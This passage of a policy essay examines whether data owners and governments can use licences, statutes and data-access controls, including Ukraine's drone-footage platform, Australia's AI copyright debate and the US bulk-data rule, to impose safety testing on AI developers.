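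These figures come from licence labels, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. A negotiated contract with one large developer should work better, since the data owner knows who signed it. But an application developer that saw the terms might not have to obey them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no agreement on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes, however, that people with rights in the training data may assert claims over that data.

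### A worked bargain

Suppose a publisher owns an archive that would cost a developer $80 million to replace, by licensing other archives and paying experts to fill the gaps. The developer will accept the publisher's terms only if:

P + C ≤ A

P is the price, C is what the safety terms cost the developer, and A is the cost of its best alternative, here $80 million. Suppose outside testing costs $3 million and each week's delay to the new model reduces profit by $30 million.

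| Safety terms | Cost of terms | Highest price the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80 million |
| Testing without delay | $3 million | $77 million |
| Testing and a one-week delay | $33 million | $47 million |
| Testing and a two-week delay | $63 million | $17 million |
| Testing and a three-week delay | $93 million | None, even if the archive were free |

Developers will readily agree to terms that add little cost. If a developer already pays for outside tests, a licence requiring them adds almost no cost and mainly gives a second party the right to complain if the tests stop. A developer would refuse the terms that would restrain it most, such as holding back a model until it passes the tests.

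The alternative may also cost less than $80 million. If a developer thinks that using the archive without permission carries a 25% chance of having to pay $200 million later, its expected cost is $50 million. A developer that cares only about the average cost would then pay the publisher at most $17 million for a licence that requires a one-week delay.

Data owners could ask for more by negotiating jointly. If two archives are substitutes, neither owner can charge much, but losing both might cost the developer several hundred million dollars. A joint licence could then require a delay that neither owner could get alone. This is the best argument for collective bargaining over safety, though the group would still have to decide how much of its gain to take in cash rather than in safety conditions.

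### From a breach to a remedy

Suppose the two sides agree on $40 million, outside testing and a one-week delay. The developer pays, then releases the model on the original date without the tests.

To enforce a safety condition, the publisher first has to find out that the developer has breached it. A missing certificate would be obvious, but a superficial test or a leak of the weights might not be. The contract should therefore give the publisher a right to audit, and perhaps allow the evaluator to report problems directly, so that the publisher doesn't have to depend on a whistleblower.

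If the developer breaches the testing condition, the publisher can stop supplying new articles and sue. Proving the breach would probably be easier than proving a loss, because the publisher has its $40 million and its archive is no less valuable. The publisher could argue that it accepted a lower price in return for the testing and ask for the difference. The parties could instead agree in advance on a sum for breach, but American courts can refuse to enforce a sum that has no reasonable relation to the expected loss. A discount that the developer earns by delivering the certificate might be safer than a penalty for failing to deliver it.

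An injunction would be more useful than damages. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court case, an owner seeking a permanent injunction must show, among other things, that it has suffered harm that money can't repair. A danger to the public would help meet the test's public interest requirement, but the publisher must still show harm to itself. A judge might order the promised tests, but seems less likely to take a popular model off the market because of one missing test, unless testing then turns up alarming results.

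Finally, the publisher might ask the court to order deletion of the model. Orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, provide some precedent. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos. It had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

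These orders show that deletion is a realistic remedy for a small model. But both came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether deletion was proportionate. They also enforced consumer-protection and children's privacy law, which a publisher can't use to enforce its licence. The FTC might investigate if the developer falsely told the public that it had completed the tests, so a clause requiring a public statement could be worth including.

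Deleting a frontier model would destroy an asset worth far more than the archive. Removing only the archive's contribution would be fairer, but *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that removing works from a trained model is much harder than removing them from a dataset. The court that approved the Anthropic book settlement rejected class members' requests to order the deletion of models. A contract could require the developer to delete the model after a serious breach, but developers would presumably charge a great deal to agree to that, if they agreed at all.

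### The same duty in a statute

A legislature could require the same tests and delay from every developer above a compute threshold. A developer couldn't avoid the duty by buying a different archive, so the $80 million limit wouldn't apply. The delay would probably also cost the developer less than under a private licence, because its largest competitors would be held back too. A regulator could enforce the duty without proving that it had lost money, and the duty wouldn't depend on whether training is fair use.

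Existing statutes are less demanding than this. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but doesn't require an outside test before each release. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. A week's delay in the example costs thirty times as much, so a developer that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than delay. In the EU, the Commission can go further and require a company to withdraw a model.

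A licence can still cover some models that a threshold misses. A small biological model may be trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, but the owner of the data it needs could require tests anyway. An owner can also set terms now, without waiting for legislation.

### Ukraine's drone footage

Ukraine can enforce its terms for using drone footage without going to court first, because its defence ministry keeps the files on a platform called Avengers Labs. The dataset contains 5 million labelled frames and is still growing, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

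A government resolution of March 2026 set the rules, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. The process works roughly as follows:

1. A company sends the ministry a proposal, with evidence about its owners and any sanctions or links to Russia. The ministry has 30 days to review it.
2. The company signs an agreement that sets the territory and duration, confidentiality, how the ministry will monitor compliance, and who is liable for a breach.
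3. The company trains and tests its model on the platform. The rules forbid any direct access that would let it copy, extract or transfer the footage.

guywj describes the scheme as one for American AI partners, but British companies will be the first foreign users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. Up to 12 will join more than 30 Ukrainian ones. The ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers, as Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports. Denmark signed a letter of intent on AI and data cooperation in November (Singsit (2026), in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

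An owner with the ministry's power to change or end access could use it for safety. For example, the owner could renew access every three months only if the developer produced a certificate for its last model. The owner wouldn't have to prove a loss or argue about covenants, and a developer that skipped a test would lose access at the next renewal.

Ending access to data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Unlike a newspaper that licenses its articles, Ukraine keeps some control over the AI models developed in its project, because the resolution counts them as military goods and Asters says their international transfer remains subject to export controls.

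Ukraine's position is also weaker than the access rules suggest. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, argue that Ukraine can't credibly threaten to cut off partners completely, because it depends on their military support. They add that the United States and Israel have their own combat data, though of a different kind, and that synthetic data is improving. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that another military dataset, open to NATO and Ukrainian users, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war.

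This approach suits specialised data that a developer needs repeatedly, like the pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues would keep in trusted research environments. It works poorly for a newspaper archive, because a frontier developer would have to do a huge pre-training run on the publisher's computers.

### Who would bargain for safety?

A commercial publisher has little reason to use its bargaining power for safety. In the worked example, asking for a two-week delay on top of the tests lowers the most it can charge from $77 million to $17 million. The publisher bears the whole loss, while everyone shares any reduction in risk. A competitor that asks only for money can also offer the developer a better deal. Company directors would find it hard to justify the safety conditions to shareholders.

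Some data owners have motives besides the licence fee. A virology laboratory could expect blame if its measurements helped someone make a weapon, and a university or an Indigenous community may care more about how people use its data than about the money.

Schmit, Doerr and Wagner proposed a specialist body to enforce licences in an article in *Science*, which *How to troll for good* summarises. Their scheme combines copyleft licences with the methods of a "patent troll", a company that makes its money by enforcing patents rather than using them. They suggest in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023) that the body could collect fines, reward whistleblowers and issue recalls of harmful models or data. It would enforce licences when owners lack the money or interest to sue. But it would be accountable to the community of AI developers, and a frontier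 company has no obvious reason to put its models under such a licence.

Unlike a commercial owner, a public body could accept $17 million, or nothing, and give up income in exchange for safer conduct. A government could put the same testing terms in licences for health records, public broadcasters' archives and state-funded research, so that developers couldn't get weaker terms from one agency than from another. Chan and colleagues' public data trust would apply similar terms to web text. The government could also make breaking the terms an offence, so that public prosecutors could enforce them without having to prove a financial loss.

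Public owners of data may have priorities other than safety, though. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, the defence minister says that Ukraine wants faster progress on autonomous systems in return for access. The published eligibility criteria for companies cover sanctions, ownership and links to Russia, but not how a company tests its models. A health service might similarly prefer cheaper diagnostic tools to a test for dangerous capabilities. A legislature that wanted such tests would have to write them into the agency's licensing rules, because otherwise the agency would probably give them up in exchange for other benefits.

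## Can one country's data rules bind developers elsewhere?

A legislature can make safety tests a condition of licensing its own agencies' data, but many developers train their models in other countries. Chip controls reach those developers because chip production depends on a few suppliers. The United States restricts its own exports and also some chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that needs those tools therefore has to follow American rules about selling to Chinese customers. Smugglers get some chips past the controls, but the buyer's government can't lift the controls by changing its own law.

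Copyright is territorial, so each country decides whether copying on its territory needs permission. Japan and Singapore already allow a good deal of AI training without permission. A country that wants its data rules to bind developers abroad has to rely on lawsuits in its own courts, conditions on selling in its market, or custody of data that nobody else has.

### The Australian dispute

Australia has no general fair-use doctrine, and developers say its copyright law keeps them from training models there. In an October 2025 release, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, Attorney-General Rowland ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception and opened talks on whether to create a paid collective licence for AI. That December the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, called changes to copyright law "premature"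 and recommended three years of monitoring, according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*. The government was still ruling out an exception the following spring, as Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) records.

AI companies then offered to pay into a fund for creators every year and invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for an exemption, according to *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had visited in March and April, when the company was considering Australia as its second training base. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the offer split the governing Labor party. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to reject it. *Albanese pledges to strengthen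 copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (AdNews, 2026) quotes him as saying that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control".

Two months later, a senator tabled confidential consultation papers that seemed to point the other way. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under one, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights holders could train on all other unprotected Australian material. Under the other, known as extended collective licensing, developers would make deals with collecting societies, which could also license non-members' work. Under both, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work.

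Later accounts of the options differ. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) describes them as either a minimum number of deals or payments into a central fund. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a rights-holder group, lists statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas, and notes that the government has released no legislative text.

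A quota would probably leave most owners with little bargaining power. If a developer needed deals with 20 of 100 publishers, it could sign with the 20 cheapest and train on the other 80 publishers' work without paying, unless they had opted out. Extended collective licensing is better for small owners because a collecting society bargains for everyone in the field, but an owner who wanted safety conditions would have to persuade the society to seek them or opt out.

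Much of the published criticism comes from rights-holder lobbies, while the companies have made much of their case in meetings with ministers. The companies argue that it isn't practical to negotiate with every creator. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, replied that supermarkets deal with more suppliers than AI companies seem willing to. His comparison works for large publishers but not for the millions of people who post on the web. Sims also warned that Australia could become a copyright "tax haven", and News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories fear it could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide". Both warnings suggest, only partly correctly, that developers want something from Australia that they can't get in the United States. Judge Alsup has already allowed Anthropic to train on books it bought, although the wider legal question there is unsettled.

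Foreign copyright owners have their own reasons to object. The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) says the change would apply to authors from any country. The Digital Creators Coalition says a fund for Australians alone would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which promises equal treatment for American owners. Sims thinks overseas owners might also challenge the plan under Australia's constitution, which requires "just terms" when the government acquires property.

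The latest official step is a report from the joint committee on AI, which both houses of parliament set up in August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). On 24 November the committee asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the report doesn't say how payment would work, and expects draft legislation in early 2027. Shine Lawyers is investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that a payment scheme assumes developers may train on creators' work if they pay, while the class action would rest on the claim that they needed consent.

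So far, Australia's law seems to have had more effect on where companies train than on what they train on. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to lease part of a proposed $32 billion data-centre hub in Queensland. Information Age expects the company to run Claude there but not train it unless the law changes. OpenAI's head of global policy called copyright a "gating problem" for training in Australia. But either company can train in another country on copies of Australian books and articles it already has. Keeping the law strict may therefore cost Australia some investment without giving its writers much control.

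Rights holders would answer that every country could reason this way until none protected them. The head of the music-rights body APRA AMCOS accused the companies of pressing governments "one country at a time". That is a fair argument for countries to act together, but Australia would still have little power alone. The papers list compensation, control and certainty among their principles, but none of the options, as reported, includes safety conditions.

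### Models trained abroad

If courts treated a trained model as a copy of its training data, training in a more permissive country wouldn't help a developer much, because a copyright owner could object when the developer brought the model into the owner's country. Getty Images tried this approach in Britain against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

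In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy of its pictures. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but found that the weights didn't store the pictures. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026. A win for Getty could give British owners of any kind of copyright work a claim against models trained anywhere. For now, the ruling suggests that a developer can avoid British copyright law by training abroad, at least if the model doesn't contain copies.

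A week after the High Court's ruling, the Munich court reached a different result in GEMA's case against OpenAI. It treated lyrics that the models had memorised as copies inside the models, and held OpenAI, not the user, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which came from a court of first instance. The results differ partly because the Munich court had evidence that the models could repeat the lyrics. The legal tests also differ, so the same model could be lawful in the UK but infringe copyright in Germany.

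A country can regulate a model's answers more easily than training done abroad, because users receive the answers in their own country. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini model that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow its adviser. Even if it does, a developer could respond by blocking answers that copy articles word for word, while keeping what the model learned from them.

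The EU's AI Act tries to apply directly to training done abroad. Its preamble says that a provider's duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from weaker copyright rules elsewhere. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties by itself, and lawyers disagree about how far this one can extend copyright, which is territorial, beyond the EU. The Act lets the Commission penalise a provider whose policy is inadequate, even if no copyright owner has won a case, but it doesn't make copying in Texas an infringement under French law.

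The Digital Creators Coalition warns that models trained in Australia under a weaker law could be barred from the European Union and the United States. The EU's rule gives this warning some support, but banning the import of a model would go much further than that rule, and the one British ruling on imported models went against the copyright owner.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

The United States has also tried controlling data at the point of sale. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted Americans' dealings in sensitive personal data with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also covers companies that are at least half-owned from those countries, and many people who live there or work for such companies. The rule applies once the data passes a threshold within 12 months:

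| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

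Some data about government staff and sites has no minimum. The thresholds apply even if the seller has encrypted the data or removed people's names. The rules forbid selling or licensing any of it in bulk to a covered buyer, as well as nearly any deal that gives such a buyer access to bulk genomic data. For the other categories, an American company may still hire a covered supplier or employee, or accept a covered investor, if it follows federal security requirements. Exemptions include some federally funded research and clinical trials.

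These thresholds, which count people, are much easier to apply than a threshold in tokens, because a seller knows roughly how many people are in a database and the number doesn't depend on how often a developer trains on it. The rule also covers small volumes of data that a compute threshold would miss. Stored compactly, 100 human genomes take up less than 80 gigabytes and fit on a memory card.

The rule binds Americans directly and foreigners mostly through contracts. For example, an American company that sells bulk data to a buyer in Germany must make the buyer promise not to resell it to a covered country or person, and must report any breach it learns of. In one of the rule's examples, licensing a chatbot to a covered buyer can count as selling the health records it was trained on if the chatbot can reproduce them. This addresses the transfer of data inside a model more directly than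 the copyright cases do.

But the rule has large gaps as a control on frontier AI. It doesn't cover ordinary web text or most of the expert-written answers that American vendors sell to Chinese labs, because these aren't records about people. It also excludes pathogen data found in human samples, so it wouldn't restrict the data that worries Bloomfield and colleagues most.

Little is known about enforcement. The Justice Department said it would be lenient until July 2025 with companies making a good-faith effort to comply, and companies have had to audit restricted deals since that October. The department doesn't seem to have announced a penalty by the end of that year. Civil fines can reach twice the value of a deal, and a deliberate violation can mean up to 20 years in prison. But files can cross a border without a customs check, so the government depends heavily on companies' records,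 self-reports and whistleblowers.

A government can restrict foreign access more easily when it already holds the data. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in the same six countries. It didn't need a foreign court or the institutions' cooperation, but it couldn't retrieve data that researchers had already downloaded.

### How quickly outsiders could catch up

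A data rule that only some developers obey could let the others take the lead. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

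If a strict data rule set American developers back by six months and had no effect on Moonshot, Moonshot would go from three months behind them to three months ahead, based on Raschka's figure. It would roughly catch up with them in cybersecurity, based on Epoch AI's figure.

Developers outside the country's rules would probably slow down too. Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, and a developer that trains on the leading models' answers has less to copy if those models stop improving. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips. The estimates of the gap leave out models that the leading companies haven't released, so the real gap is probably larger. Still, a country whose lead is measured in months can't easily impose an expensive restriction on general training data by itself.

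The estimates of how far Chinese labs lag are a poor guide to capabilities that depend on hazardous data. They are based on general tests and cybersecurity, where developers can find substitutes for most of the data. A Chinese lab that was three months behind on those tests could be years behind at predicting how a virus mutates if the necessary measurements existed only in a secure American facility.

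### When market access is enough

Conditions on selling in a market work best when complying costs a developer less than leaving the market would. The EU's opt-outs probably pass this test for most large developers, because Fan and colleagues found that respecting opt-outs reduced a model's general knowledge only slightly, while ignoring them risks a fine. A developer also has a reason to apply the rule worldwide, because training a frontier model twice, once for Europe and once for everyone else, would be very expensive. Rules on a model's answers lack this advantage, because a company can cheaply change the answers from country to country.

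A more expensive rule could lead a developer to stay out of that market. Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although they could still use products that others had built with those models. If the EU demanded the removal of a fifth of the training data, more companies might do the same, or delay releasing their models there.

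Conditions on market access put much less pressure on a developer that earns its money at home. A Chinese company with few European customers could ignore the EU's copyright duties and still publish its weights for anyone to download. The duties formally apply to open models too, but the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no European business. It could press hosting sites to remove the files, though copies would remain elsewhere. A model that a foreign developer uses only on its own servers may never reach the European market.

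The same limit applies to pathogen data. An American Pathogen Data Board could control what American laboratories release, but a foreign university could run a similar experiment and post the results. The United States could not pressure that university by refusing to buy its products, because it sells none. To prevent such releases, the governments that fund this work would have to agree on which results to restrict. There are far fewer of these governments than websites, but more of them than makers of the most advanced chips.
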